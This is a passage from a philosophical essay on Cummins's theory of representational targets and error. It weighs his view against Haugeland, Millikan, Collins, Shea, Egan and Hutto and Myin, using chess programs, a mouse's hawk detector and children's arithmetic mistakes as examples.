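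Haugeland thought that much of our grasp of the world is practical know-how, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle, and does not involve beliefs or other attitudes towards propositions. So he could reply that commitment to chess is a practical ability of this sort, which players show by looking again when something seems wrong. This would avoid the circle, but it would also make commitment look more like something a functional description could capture.

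Another objection to Haugeland is that his account leaves no room for mistakes in the standards themselves. He says that modifying the constitutive skills changes the game. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* argues that this may be true of chess but is much less plausible elsewhere. If we discovered that all cats had always been robots, his theory would imply that there were no cats, but it seems more natural to say that we had been wrong about cats. Haugeland also treats rationality as the standard that makes something a belief, so strictly speaking nobody could have inconsistent beliefs, although almost everyone does.

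The theory of targets can allow for mistakes about the rules. Suppose a beginner thinks that pawns capture straight ahead. If the beginner learned to keep track of positions in order to play chess with other people, the target could be the chess position from the start, and the beginner would simply have the rule wrong. Haugeland's account might suggest instead that the beginner was playing a different game until somebody explained the rule. Even on the theory of targets, a beginner who was wrong about nearly all the rules might not be aiming at chess positions yet, if a mechanism's function depends partly on the rules that the rest of the system applies.

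### A chess program without commitment

A program might play strong chess but do nothing that Haugeland would call holding itself to the rules. The best argument that such a program does not have chess positions as targets is that nothing in it distinguishes chess from any other activity with the same structure. If a delivery company discovered that its depots, vans and permitted routes corresponded exactly to squares, pieces and legal moves, it could use the program to plan deliveries without changing a line of code. The matrix in CURRENT_POSITION would then be for the locations of vans.

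The program would also follow different rules without detecting an error. If someone altered one table so that bishops moved like knights, it would plan accordingly. A human player would protest, or at least notice that this was no longer chess. So it seems that people hold the program to the rules of chess, and that the program's aim at chess positions really belongs to them.

The opposing argument starts from the program's mistakes. When its matrix leaves out a bishop and it makes a terrible move, the obvious explanation is that it misrepresented the position. For that to be true, the position must be the program's target, but the program need not care about chess. It also doesn't matter that a designer gave the program its function. A designer gives a fuel gauge its function too, and the gauge can represent the fuel level without taking responsibility for its readings.

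Some people also seem able to represent a thing without commitment. A cheat who moves a rook while the opponent is out of the room does not hold the pieces to the rules, but must represent the position accurately to benefit from the move. Haugeland might reply that the cheat does hold the game to its standards in the relevant sense, because the cheat knows the move is illegal and takes care to hide it. This is a good reply, but it reduces commitment to something close to knowing what counts as a violation and responding to it suitably.

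A program could also detect violations of the rules, recheck its observations before treating a violation as real, and eventually give up the game. Suppose a chess robot photographs the board after each of its opponent's moves and compares the photograph with every position that a legal move could have produced. If none matches, the robot takes another photograph. After three failures, it stops the game and calls an arbiter. Haugeland would presumably say that the robot is still only executing its instructions. But he would then have to explain why what the robot lacks affects what its matrix is about, and not just whether we can hold the robot responsible for it.

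The argument for the program seems stronger on Cummins's definition of a target, because that definition requires only a function. The delivery example shows that people outside the program help settle which function its matrix has. This was also true of the coin machine in Panama, and it doesn't stop the program from having a target. But it does give Haugeland good grounds for the narrower claim that the program's aboutness is derivative.

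### Degrees and thresholds

Haugeland's distinction between original and derivative intentionality suggests a threshold, which he thought only human beings have crossed, as far as anyone knows. Cummins has no comparable threshold, so an edge detector can have a target just as a mathematician can. He says that "intends" is a technical term when applied to mechanisms like the edge detector, but a natural extension of the ordinary use. When a person deliberately uses a representation, the target is literally what the person intends to represent.

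There may still be an important division between the edge detector and the mathematician. Gualtiero Piccinini and a co-author argue that neuroscientists have found representations in the brain, but that this does not by itself explain how thoughts can be about things. The two want to identify a distinctively mental kind of representation that would explain the puzzling features of thought. If they are right, a theory of targets that covers edge detectors could be correct and still leave out much of what people want to know about minds. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin divide the cases differently, allowing that simple creatures can target things without representing any content.

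For particular kinds of target, some of the necessary equipment does come all at once. A program either has a working space where it can try out moves without changing its record of the board, or it doesn't. Without this space, the position after a trial move cannot be its target in the way Cummins describes. Other requirements can be met in part. If a program applied every rule of chess except *en passant*, a rare kind of pawn capture, it would be odd to deny that it aims at chess positions. If a programmer kept removing rules, that description would become less and less apt, but no particular rule would mark the point at which it became false.

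Responses to violations also vary in degree. Haugeland describes both kinds of skill as resilient, and *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, which draws on his work, argues that genuine rule-following requires resilience. The chess robot could take two more photographs before stopping, or twenty, and it could also try a different camera or work back through the earlier moves. It is hard to see which of these additions would turn checking into commitment. If Haugeland is right that there is a sharp threshold, it probably depends on something other than how persistently a system checks.

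Greater sophistication can give a system new kinds of target, not just more targets. Even a fairly simple system can have any number of targets, because a visual system that can represent only the layout in front of it has a new one whenever the observer moves. The chess machine's working space gives it a new *kind* of target. These kinds do not come in a fixed order. A program that receives its moves as text can aim at chess positions, including those that would follow imagined moves, without being able to aim at edges or a spatial layout. An animal might have excellent vision but never anticipate anything beyond its next meal.

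Some added abilities let a system aim at absent things without making its targets more abstract. The dog needs extra abilities to expect food because the food is absent, but expected food is no more abstract than food in the bowl. A chess position, however, is more abstract than a layout of pieces. The pieces may be right in front of the player, but their arrangement is a chess position because of a set of rules, which apply equally to wood, plastic and bottle caps.

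Haugeland's theory gives some reason to expect more sophisticated systems to have more determinate targets. Each new standard can make more findings incompatible, which rules out more candidates for what the system is getting right or wrong. If a program only displays its matrix on a screen, the target may be just an arrangement of pieces. If it also uses the matrix to decide whether White may castle, a matrix without that information is incomplete. But an extra use can also create confusion, as it did for the variable with two uses in Johnson's grade-averaging program.

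Abstract targets can be more determinate than concrete ones. In the proof about √2, the theorem and the method of proof settle which proposition the opening supposition has to express. An edge is much more concrete, but we can't say whether the edge of a shadow should count as part of the detector's target without knowing how the rest of the visual system uses the detector's output.

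## Telling a mistake from a different target

In the chapter after *More about Error*, Cummins describes a machine that looks like a calculator and has to add 19, 18 and 25. The units come to 22, so it writes a 2 and should carry 20, but it carries 10 and gives the total as 52 instead of 62. Two descriptions fit everything the machine did. It could be an adder that has misrepresented a carry, or it could be a "shmadder", a device that computes a function just like addition except in cases like this one, so that it has made no mistake.

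They disagree about the target of the "10". If the machine is an adder, the target is the correct carry, 20, but if it is a shmadder, the target is whatever the other function requires at that point, which is 10. More generally, when a state doesn't match its supposed target, either the system has made an error or someone has assigned the wrong target. The second diagnosis is always available, because one can invent a target to match any state. Anyone who accepted it every time would never find an error, so choosing between the two takes evidence besides the mismatch itself. It also helps to know whether the system could have represented the supposed target at all.

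### Forced and unforced errors

*More about Error* classifies errors by whether the system had anything better to use. Let R be the system's scheme for representing a domain T, meaning the whole set of representations it can use for things in T. The system makes a *forced* error in applying r to a target t when:

1. R is the system's scheme for representing T.
2. The system applies r, which belongs to R, to t.
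3. Nothing in R represents t.

The error is *unforced* if the first two conditions hold and R contains something that represents t, but r does not represent t. LOOK-AHEAD's mistake about the position after M was unforced, because the machine could have constructed a matrix of P2. But if the target included White's right to castle and the matrices could not record that right, any matrix the machine constructed would be a forced error.

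Cummins calls a scheme *expressively adequate* if it has the resources to represent its domain. The same scheme can be adequate for one domain and not for another. The Fahrenheit scale can represent which of two days is warmer, and by how many degrees, but not the ratio of their temperatures, because its zero is arbitrary. Measured from absolute zero, a day at 40°F is about 4 per cent hotter than a day at 20°F, not twice as hot. Cummins gives no general definition of adequacy because he doubts that a precise one could cover every kind of scheme.

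A forced error may also leave no single best answer. Suppose a mapmaker has three colours and wants every boundary to appear as a change of colour. If four territories each border the other three, two neighbours must share a colour, and one of the six boundaries will disappear. The mapmaker can choose which boundary to lose, but every choice keeps the other five.

Sometimes a scheme contains the right representation but the system cannot use it. Galileo represented time by vertical lengths and velocity by horizontal ones, so the area of a figure represented the distance a body had travelled. Steady acceleration gives a right triangle, but uneven acceleration gives a "triangle" with a curved side. Its area still represents the distance, but Galileo could not compare that area with others using the geometry of his day.

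Forced and unforced errors should respond differently to correction. Someone who has never heard of voles may have no choice but to classify a vole as a mouse. A zoologist who does so in poor light has made an unforced error and could correct it with a second look. According to *More about Error*, forced errors should not respond to what the person knows, but unforced errors should, unless they arise in a process that has no access to that knowledge. Forced errors are also harder to remove, because the system has to acquire a new scheme.

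### Aiming at what one cannot represent

Forced errors are possible only if a system can aim at something it cannot represent. Cummins's theory allows this because an intender can have a job it lacks the materials to do.

His example is Kant's view that the visual system constructs Euclidean images. Since physical space is not exactly Euclidean, every image of it would be slightly wrong (though Kant himself did not think so). A theory that identifies a representation's content with whatever the system correctly applies it to rules out representations that never apply correctly. People practically never apply visual images to anything except non-Euclidean space, so the theory would imply that the images have non-Euclidean content.

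Millikan objects that an error can be called forced only relative to a rule for matching representations with things. A suitable rule can match almost any structure to almost any other, so something in R would match t after all. Her example is the honeybee's dance, in which turning the dance by 20 degrees corresponds to a 20-degree change in the direction of the nectar. If the bees' rule covers only directions and distances along the ground, no dance represents nectar directly overhead. But without a fixed rule, we could pair some dance with that location too.

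For Millikan, the relevant rule is the one the system's design requires it to use. If she is right, then to tell whether an error is forced, we have to examine both the representations and how the rest of the system reads them. The distinction still holds despite this objection, but it is harder to apply than Cummins's three conditions suggest.

### Crows and hawks

Some invented numbers show how Cummins's field mouse can do well with an inaccurate way of recognising hawks. He distinguishes a representation's accuracy from its *effectiveness*, which is how well it serves the system that uses it.

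Suppose 100 birds fly over, 95 of them crows and 5 of them hawks. A fast detector flags 30 crows and all 5 hawks. A slow detector flags only 2 crows but misses 1 hawk. If the target is whether the bird is a hawk, the fast detector makes 30 errors and the slow one makes 3:

fast: (65 + 5) / 100 = 70% correct

slow: (93 + 4) / 100 = 97% correct

The mouse may still be better off with the fast detector. Suppose it loses c from a needless flight and m from a missed hawk. It then loses 30c with the fast detector and 2c + m with the slow one, so the fast detector is better whenever m is more than 28c. A needless flight takes a little time and energy, while a missed hawk may kill the mouse, so this condition is easy to meet.

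In Cummins's own version, the slow detector misses no hawks either, and its only fault is that it takes too long. He warns against concluding that the individual mistakes are useful. The comparison is between two ways of recognising birds, and representing a crow as a hawk still wastes the mouse's time and energy.

Suppose the target is "possible danger" instead of "hawk", where a possible danger is any bird whose outline could be a hawk's at first glance. Suppose also that the possible dangers are the 5 hawks and the 30 crows that the fast detector flags, and that these crows include the 2 that the slow detector flags. The fast detector then makes no errors, while the slow one makes 29, because it misses 28 of these crows and 1 hawk.

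| Target | Errors, fast detector | Errors, slow detector |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 30 | 3 |
| Possible danger | 0 | 29 |

Neither detector has changed, but the one that was more accurate is now less accurate. We therefore cannot use the number of errors to decide which target is right. The fast detector's perfect score is not evidence for "possible danger" either, because I defined that category to fit what the detector flags. If every bird counted as a possible danger, the fast detector would make 65 errors and the slow one 94. To defend one of these targets, a person would have to show that something else in the mouse depends on that category.

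Cummins doubts that evolution can settle such questions. Tolerating false alarms was a good policy, so flights from harmless birds were surely among the uses that helped the mechanism to spread. But this does not seem enough to rule out "hawk" as the target. The flights from crows were a drawback of the policy, which was worthwhile because it also led to escapes from hawks. A mouse that ran from 30 crows and no hawks would have gained nothing. On the selected-effect account of function, this is a reason to treat the flights from crows as errors, although it may not settle whether the target is hawks or predators in general.

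### Children's mistakes in arithmetic

Psychologists have faced a similar choice in explaining why children get simple arithmetic problems wrong. In *The role of understanding in solving word problems* (1988), Denise Cummins and three colleagues investigated whether the difficulty lay in the arithmetic or the language. Koedinger and Nathan report some of the results in *The Real Story Behind Story Problems* (2004). First graders attempted 18 types of one-step problem, each as a story and as a sum in numerals. In one story, Mary has six marbles and John has two, and the child has to say how many fewer John has. The children answered this correctly 27 per cent of the time but always got 6 − 2 right. The stories were harder than the sums for 14 of the 18 types and equally hard for the other 4.

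The children could evidently do the subtraction. The team tested their understanding by asking them to recall problems, before or after solving them, and to supply the final question for incomplete problems. Children who answered correctly also tended to recall the problem's structure accurately and to supply a suitable question. Those who answered incorrectly had misunderstood the problem and correctly solved the version they had in mind.

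Suppose Joe has eight marbles, which is five more than Tom has, and the question is how many Tom has. A child who thinks Tom has five more than Joe will answer 13, and one who thinks Tom has five will answer 5. The psychologist Elsbeth Stern describes these as the two typical mistakes: using the wrong operation and repeating a number from the text. She reports that in the 1988 study, children in both cases mentally restructured the problem to fit the error. Some of them may have reached a wrong answer first and then changed their memory of the problem, so what children recall before solving it is better evidence of misunderstanding than what they recall afterwards.

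The team also reproduced the children's error patterns in a computer model by changing how it interpreted language rather than its knowledge of sets. This suggests that the errors were unforced, though it shows only that misunderstanding the words is enough to produce them. Followers of Jean Piaget, who thought that children's reasoning develops in stages, hold that first graders' mistakes are forced because the children cannot yet represent the relations involved.

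Experiments with different wording give some evidence against the Piagetians. In a 1983 study by Hudson, which Koedinger and Nathan describe, nursery school children were asked about five birds and three worms. Only 17 per cent of their answers were correct when he asked how many more birds there were than worms, compared with 83 per cent when he asked how many birds would not get a worm. So most of the children could represent the two sets well enough to find the difference. But the second question also suggests an easier method, matching birds with worms and counting the birds left over, so it may have helped the children calculate the answer as well as understand the question.

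Vicente, Orrantia and Verschaffel (2007), in *Influence of situational and conceptual rewording on word problem solving*, compared two ways of rewriting word problems. In their first study, they gave two-step problems to 79 third graders, 64 fourth graders and 65 fifth graders. One version added detail to the story, while another made the relations between the quantities explicit. The extra detail didn't help, but stating the relations did, especially for younger children and difficult problems. Denise Cummins's team had also found no benefit from putting problems into richer stories for second and third graders. The children seem to have needed help with the relations between the quantities.

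These experiments reveal much about where the errors come from, but very little about the target. Even if the children's answers were correct solutions to other problems, those problems need not have been the target all along, because reading a problem and solving it are separate steps, each with its own target. When a child reads the text, the target is the problem the teacher set, and the child's representation of it is an error. When the child then works out an answer, the target depends on the problem the child has represented, just as the target of POSITION_AFTER_M depends on the moves stored in M. The answer 13 is correct at that second step, although the teacher is right to mark it wrong.

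The researchers assumed the children were trying to understand the problem on the page. The recall task gives this some support, because a child who recalls the altered problem is presenting it as the one the teacher set. A child who got bored and deliberately solved a different problem would have had a different target, and might well have remembered the original perfectly.

### The hollow face

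The inside of a mask usually looks like an ordinary face, with the nose sticking out towards the viewer. By the reasoning in *More about Error*, this is a forced error, because people seem unable to see a nose as concave.

But the error may not be forced. People can see that the inside of a bowl is hollow, so their visual scheme can represent concave surfaces in general. Perhaps it cannot combine a concave surface with a face, or perhaps it can but nearly always selects the wrong representation. Testing the same person under other conditions would help to decide. If the mask looks hollow when they come closer and use both eyes, then their visual scheme can represent a hollow face, and the original error was unforced.

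The viewer's knowledge is less helpful for telling whether the error is forced. Someone who has just put a hand inside the mask knows that it is hollow and may still see a face that bulges outwards. Cummins would expect this if the error were forced, but also if it were unforced and arose in a part of the visual system that has no access to what the person knows.

A quick reach towards the nose could provide better evidence. If the hand went to the nose's true position while the face still looked convex, some part of the visual system would have represented the depth correctly, so the illusion would not be due to a general inability to represent the depth of a hollow face. If the hand stopped short, where the nose appeared to be, the same misrepresentation would probably be guiding both the viewer's perception and movement.

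The parts that guide reaching and walking need accurate information about where things are, and they will fail if the visual system's guess is wrong. This is a better reason to treat the layout as the visual system's target than anything about the illusion itself. Someone might object that the target is the most likely shape given the light reaching the eye, so the system has made no mistake. Faces almost always bulge outwards, so a convex face could well be the best guess, but a good guess can still be wrong. Cummins points out that representational errors often come from good inferential routines working with incomplete or misleading information. If the target were always whatever the evidence made most likely, a system could never be justified and mistaken at once.

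### Evidence that the system has made a mistake

Correction is some of the best evidence of error. Suppose a chess robot finds that its matrix lacks a bishop that is on the board. If it adds the bishop to the matrix and recalculates its move, it is treating the board as the standard for the matrix. If it took the bishop off the board instead, the matrix would be working more like a plan than a record. Adding the bishop to the matrix is especially good evidence of error if the robot also repairs the routine that left it out.

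But a system can adjust itself to become more effective rather than more accurate. After a narrow escape, the mouse's fast detector might become more sensitive and flag 50 crows instead of 30. Its accuracy at recognising hawks would fall from 70 to 50 per cent, but the change might save the mouse's life. The target could still be "hawk", which we would wrongly rule out if we assumed that every adjustment moves a system closer to its target. Systems also commonly make mistakes that they never detect, as the original chess machine did, so a lack of correction is not evidence of a different target.

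The pattern of failures is another kind of evidence. Cummins imagines an excellent planner who arranges a wedding badly because of distorted memories of the couple's parents. A false representation explains both this failure and the success of the planner's other projects, which don't depend on what the family is like. Those successes would be hard to explain if the planner were bad at planning. Similarly, if a program plays badly while its matrix omits a bishop and well once that bishop has left the board, an error in the matrix explains its play better than the idea that it has been playing a different game.

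Cummins calls such a game "schess", which is like chess except that the machine's bad moves are good ones. The rules of schess come from the machine's failures, so we can't use them to predict anything about the next game. A person who assigns a target before looking at the errors takes a greater risk of being wrong. If the target is the current position, restoring the missing bishop should improve the machine's later moves, and we can test whether it does.

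In an earlier book Cummins had accepted that the machine was playing chess on one interpretation and schess on another. By 1996 he had given up this view and said he blushed to admit having held it. On his theory of targets, what the machine's mechanisms are for should settle which game it is playing. Where a mechanism's function is unsettled, as in some descriptions of the frog, better evidence about errors will not help to tell a mistake from a different target.

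For the same reason, we may be unable to decide whether the calculator is a faulty adder or a successful shmadder. If a shop's till used its totals to charge customers, that would favour addition as its function, and the missing 10 would be an error. If we know only which digits it produces, and not who made it or what uses its output, we may have no reason to prefer either description. Cummins sees little to choose between them, since we can explain the larger system's performance by saying that it contains either one.

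Forced errors, which occur when a system lacks the representation it needs, are the hardest to tell from different targets. When an error is unforced, the system may get the same kind of thing right on other occasions, which helps show what it was aiming at. With a forced error there are no such successes, and the system cannot correct the mistake using the scheme it has. If a chess program's matrices never record the right to castle, they may all be incomplete, or their target may be only the arrangement of pieces. The matrices look the same in both cases, so the evidence has to come from the routines that read them.

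## Whether content can be kept apart from target

To say that a chess matrix misses its target, one has to know both what it represents and what it is supposed to represent. The routines that read the matrix are good evidence of its target. But if they also determine its content, content and target might always coincide, and the machine could never make an error. Cummins avoids this by giving use no role in determining content. On his view, the matrix's structure determines what it represents, and the machine's design determines its target. Millikan largely agrees with him about the design, but doubts that structure alone can determine content.

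### The case against use theories

In a correct use of a representation, the content and the target are the same. The chapter after *More about Error* describes how a theorist might exploit this. The theorist states, without mentioning meaning, a condition under which uses are correct, and then reads the content off the target in those cases:

content of r = whatever the system applies r to when the condition for correct use holds

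Cummins calls any theory of this form a use theory. In causal theories, the correct uses are those of a successful detector, while in theories based on evolution they are the uses that explain why the mechanism spread. Conceptual role semantics, which identifies meaning with a role in reasoning, fits less obviously, but Cummins includes it because he understands a representation's role as determining what the system applies it to.

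He objects that such theories undermine the notion of error, and with it the value of explaining behaviour by what a system represents. A representation can work well without being fully accurate. For example, a map that leaves out many streets may work better on an atlas page than an accurate map, which would be unreadable at that size. To explain why the mapmaker gave up some accuracy, we need a standard of accuracy that does not depend on how well the map works.

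Cummins and four colleagues made a related objection in *Representation and unexploited content* (2006), arguing that a representation can have content that the system cannot currently exploit, and that theories deriving content from biological function cannot allow for this. The matrix R1, which represents the position P1, could be an example. It puts the opponent's king at (1,7), the machine's bishop at (2,6) and its knight at (3,5), so the three pieces stand on one diagonal. Even if no routine in the machine can check whether pieces are in line, R1 still seems to represent these three as in line, and a programmer who later added such a routine could run it on matrices already stored.

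These are good reasons not to equate content with whatever a system does with a representation, but they don't show that every use theory rules out error. If a frog's past successes with food gave one of its brain states the content *food*, the state can still be wrong about today's pellet. Such a theory has trouble only with representations that are wrong in every use, such as the Euclidean images that Kant attributed to the visual system. Millikan also says that her theory depends on a representation's proper use, not its actual uses, and she refers readers to a review by Graham Macdonald for the ways Cummins had misstated her position. Her theory can probably account for the three pieces on the diagonal as well. If the machine's routines read each cell of R1 as a particular square, the squares they assign to the pieces already imply that the pieces are in line.

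### Content as a match of structure

Cummins's alternative is that a representation represents whatever it is isomorphic to. Roughly, two structures are isomorphic if one can pair their parts so that the relations match. More exactly, a structure is a set of items with certain relations among them. If R is a relation in one structure and S is the corresponding relation in the other, a one-to-one pairing f is an isomorphism when, for all items a and b in the first structure:

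a R b if and only if f(a) S f(b)

A railway map matches a railway in this way if a line joins two dots exactly when trains run directly between the two stations. The match explains why the map is useful, since a passenger can plan a journey by following lines on paper instead of riding trains. Cummins thinks mental representations explain behaviour for the same reason. They stand in for things in the world, and a system that works on them will act in a way that suits the things they represent.

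Matches are too easy to find. If we ignore all relations among four counters and among four people, the first counter can be paired with any of the four people, the second with any of the remaining three, and so on, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 pairings. All 24 are isomorphisms because there are no relations to preserve.

Adding an order narrows the possible pairings but doesn't fix the target. Three blocks of different heights can be paired with three people of different heights in six ways, and only one of these always pairs the taller block with the taller person. So the order settles which block goes with which person. But the same blocks match three cities ordered by population, or three days ordered by temperature, equally well. Any three-step order matches every other, so nothing about the blocks favours the people over the cities.

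A more complicated structure can still leave several matches. Suppose we already know that R1 is a matrix of a chessboard and which symbol stands for which piece, and we require only that neighbouring cells go with neighbouring squares. There are eight ways to do this, because the board can be turned to any of four orientations and then reflected or not. R1 therefore matches eight positions. The opponent's king is at (1,7) in P1, for example, but at (8,2) if we turn the board halfway round. The rules of chess don't eliminate any of the eight, because P1 has no pawns, and kings, bishops and knights move in the same way however the board is turned or reflected.

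Cummins accepts that a representation represents everything it matches, and all of them equally. According to Millikan, he defends this as the mathematician's usage and says it is harmless "provided it does not make representational content indiscriminate". She thinks it does. Mathematicians begin with structures whose items and relations somebody has already specified, but a paper map contains ink marks, fibres, colours and distances, and one can divide it into parts in any number of ways. If we count the whole map as a single item, it matches any other single object.

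Collins (2009) calls this the non-uniqueness problem in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*. Collins regards it as the typical failing of theories based on resemblance or isomorphism, just as the disjunction problem is the typical failing of causal theories.

### Letting the target choose the match

Knowing the target rules out some of the matches. If the machine has produced R1 to represent the current position, it doesn't matter that R1 also matches an arrangement of delivery vans. But the target doesn't determine which cell goes with which square, and we cannot choose a pairing just because it makes the representation fit its target.

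The blocks show why. Suppose a red block stands for Ann, a green one for Bob and a blue one for Cal, and that red is the tallest and blue the shortest. But Bob is the tallest person, followed by Ann and then Cal, so the blocks are wrong. If we instead let red stand for Bob and green for Ann, the blocks become right. We can always pair three blocks of different heights with three people of different heights so that the orders agree. If we could choose the pairing afterwards, then, the blocks could never be wrong. The same would happen to R3, the matrix that represented P3 when its target was P2. P2 and P3 contain the same four pieces, so some pairing of cells with squares makes R3 a perfect match for P2.

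The pairing therefore has to be settled before we compare a particular representation with its target. Let ρ be a rule for reading representations, and let ρ(r) be what r represents under that rule. The machine makes an error in applying r to a target t when

ρ(r) ≠ t

If we may choose a new rule ρ for each use so that ρ(r) = t, there can be no errors. If the machine's design fixes one rule for all its matrices, errors are possible again, even though the rule comes from how the machine is designed to use them. Similarly, in public language, people's use of the word "left" gives it its meaning, but someone giving directions can still say "left" when the turning is on the right.

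Cummins's argument from error supports less than he claims. It requires that neither content nor target determines the other on a given occasion. He concludes that content must be independent of use altogether, but a rule that the system's design fixes in advance would be enough to keep the two separate on a given occasion.

The drawback is that the same routines now help determine both the rule and the target, which makes a mismatch harder to diagnose. Collins discusses a real case in which the rule matters, from recordings of macaque monkeys' brains as they compared vibrations. In some areas, some cells fire faster as the vibration gets faster and others fire more slowly, so a rise in firing rate alone does not show whether the vibration is faster or slower. If later stages of the brain treated a cell of the second kind as one of the first, one could say either that they had misread a correct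 signal or that the signal was wrong given how they read it.

### Millikan on unapplied structures

Millikan recommends replacing the word "representation" with "isomorph" throughout Cummins's book. An isomorph may be true of many things without being about any of them. It becomes about something only when a system applies it, because until then there is nothing definite that it is supposed to match. On this view, the application of R3 to the position after M has intentional content, but R3 lying unused in memory does not.

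Cummins had already accepted most of this, since he too attributes correctness and intentionality to applications and uses, not to representations by themselves. If Millikan says that an unapplied matrix is about nothing, Cummins can agree and add that it still represents P3 in his sense. That part of the dispute is mostly about which structures to call representations.

Millikan and Cummins disagree about the reading rule. Millikan notes that a given structure could represent any chess position on some reading, and asks what makes it a correct representation of the current one. Her answer is the rule that the consumer, the part of the system that uses the structure, is designed to follow. Cummins can't give this answer while keeping content independent of use, but he seems to need some rule because, as Millikan objected, no error would be forced without one.

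Cummins and Millikan also look for structure in different places. Cummins focuses mainly on the parts of a single representation, such as the cells of a matrix. As Shea (2010) describes it in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, Millikan's theory relies on matches between a whole system of representations and the things they represent. Cummins denies that English sentences are representations in his sense, because they convey their messages by convention and need not share any structure with what they describe. Millikan replies that "John loves Jane" does belong to a system with the right structure. Swapping the names reverses who loves whom, and replacing "John" with "June" changes the lover but not the person loved. On this view, an individual representation could have very little structure of its own.

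Detectors are the extreme case. Cummins allows that detectors for quite different things might all simply light up when they succeed. A fire alarm and a burglar alarm could have identical red lamps. Whatever content the lamps share is, in his phrase, "disappearingly small", perhaps no more than a *yes*. The rest of what we learn from a lit lamp, that there is a fire or a burglar, comes from what the lamp is for. With representations this simple, the target determines nearly all of what we learn, and it makes little difference which theory of content is right.

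### Collins on pointing and saying

Collins gives causal history and structure more equal roles. He thinks a representation can be true or false only if it both picks something out and describes it. He calls these functions *f-reference* and *f-predication*, to distinguish them from reference and predication in language. In his account, causal history explains f-reference, and a match in structure explains f-predication.

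This division makes use of the fact that a structure matches many things. A predicate such as "is red" also applies to many things, and nobody considers that a defect. Multiple matches are a problem only if the match also has to determine which thing the representation is about, and Collins uses causation to do that. But a predicate still has to exclude something, so he needs some limit on which matches count. His chapter on the subject draws on measurement theory, where mathematicians prove that numbers can represent a quantity and then work out how freely those numbers can be chosen. Celsius and Fahrenheit, for example, use different numbers to represent the same temperature differences.

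F-reference resembles Cummins's target because it is what the saying has to fit. The two differ when the cause is not what the system is trying to represent. When Pavlov's dog hears the bell and expects food, the bell causes the "food" representation, but the target is the stimulus the dog expects next. The position after M, which may never occur, cannot have caused anything. Collins follows Millikan in using biological function to explain what makes a state a representation at all, and he could perhaps use function here too, since causal history alone would give him the wrong target for expectations and plans.

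### Shea on tasks

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, holds that the content of a representation must depend on how it arises from the system's inputs, how it interacts with other representations and what behaviour results. By Cummins's standards, this is a use theory. Shea begins with the tasks a system performs. These are, roughly, outcomes that it reliably brings about in varied conditions and that have become established through natural selection, by helping the organism to persist, or through learning from feedback. A state gets its content from a relation to the world that directly explains how the system performs those tasks. The relation may be a correlation or a match of structure.

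One of Shea's cases is the "cognitive map" in the rat's hippocampus, where particular cells are active when the rat is in particular places. If the connections between cells match the layout of the places, the rat can use them to find a short route. The connections will match countless other structures too, but only the match with the places explains how the rat gets to its food. So Shea, unlike Cummins, has a principled way of choosing one match from many.

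Shea's tasks serve some of the same purposes as Cummins's targets, but the two are different. The rat's task is to reach food, whereas the target of a particular use of a representation, in Cummins's terms, might be the rat's current location. Suppose the same cells are active when the rat is at a junction and when it is planning a route through that junction. The content is the junction in both cases. If the rat is somewhere else, the activity is wrong as a record of its present location but may be correct as part of a plan. Shea's theory can explain why the cells represent the junction, but it would need something like a target to tell these two uses apart.

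### Egan on mathematical and cognitive content

Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, separates two kinds of content. She illustrates them with Shadmehr and Wise's theory of how people reach for things, in which part of the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the object:

movement needed = position of object − position of hand

If the hand is at (10, 5) and a cup is at (30, 25), measured in centimetres, subtracting the hand's position from the cup's gives (20, 20). A sailor at (10, 5) who wants to reach treasure at (30, 25), measured in miles from the home port, can do the same subtraction. Both cases have the same *mathematical content*, a pair of positions and the difference between them. The mechanism would keep this content in a different part of the brain or in a different world. Its *cognitive content*, which in the first case concerns the hand and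 the cup, depends on what the organism uses the mechanism for and on what the theorist is trying to explain.

Egan's mathematical content is about as independent of use as Cummins wanted content to be, but she does not derive it from a match of structure. She agrees with his critics that such matches are too easy to find. Her account of error is also close to his. A mechanism that registers a shadow as the edge of an object may have computed its usual mathematical function correctly, and it misrepresents only relative to the task of seeing what is where.

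But Egan thinks a mechanism's task depends partly on the question the theorist wants to answer. She imagines a visual mechanism whose states correlate with the edges of objects on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an exact copy correlate with shadows, and tracking shadows helps animals there to see. A textbook for both planets could say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. For Egan, the choice between "edge" and "edgedow" depends on what best suits the readers. If targets worked like this, they would depend partly on us, as functions did in Cummins's 1975 account, where they were relative to an analysis. Cummins's theory of targets needs more than that, because the target determines whether a representation is an error. Mistaking a shadow for an edge on Earth would be an error if the target were edges,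 but the same response would be correct if the target were edgedows. It would be odd if this depended on which readers a textbook was written for.

### Targets without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go furthest in separating the two notions, holding that basic minds, such as a frog's, "target, but do not contentfully represent, specific objects and states of affairs". Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, quote this claim and identify two requirements for content behind it. A state with content must be capable of truth or falsity, and it must present its object in a particular way, as a person can think of the same planet as the morning star or as the evening star. Hutto and Myin argue that biological function cannot meet the second requirement, because natural selection works the same way however we describe what is selected for. They conclude that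 contentful thought depends on social practices and that simpler creatures lack it.

Mann and Pain reply on behalf of teleosemantics, the family of theories that derive content from biological function. They concede that correlation is not content, since a tree's rings correlate with its age but cannot misrepresent it. But they argue that a signal can be false when one mechanism has evolved to produce it and another to act on it. The function of the signal from a frog's eyes is to trigger the tongue when a fly is present, so a signal set off by a passing shadow is false. If the eyes misfire when a fly happens to be there, the signal is true by luck. They deny that content has to meet the second demand, because Millikan can explain the cases that motivated it, such as the two names for one planet, without supposing that thoughts present their objects in particular ways.

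The two sides agree on a great deal. Hutto and Myin accept that the frog's states have the function of guiding its response to certain things, and that they can fail to do so. They use a version of Millikan's theory without the truth conditions, which they call "teleosemiotics". The blog post *Radicalizing Enactivism?* calls the dispute merely verbal and asks whether "schmepresentations" would be acceptable instead. Mann and Pain share the worry but think the second demand gives the two sides something real to disagree about.

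In Cummins's terms, a creature with targets but no content could fail without being in error. The frog's tongue could miss its food, but no state of the frog could misrepresent where the food was, because error requires a mismatch between content and target. This position is coherent, and detectors with almost no content of their own come close to fitting it. If it is right about frogs, the theory of target fixation could still be true, but it would lose most of its use in explaining their mistakes.

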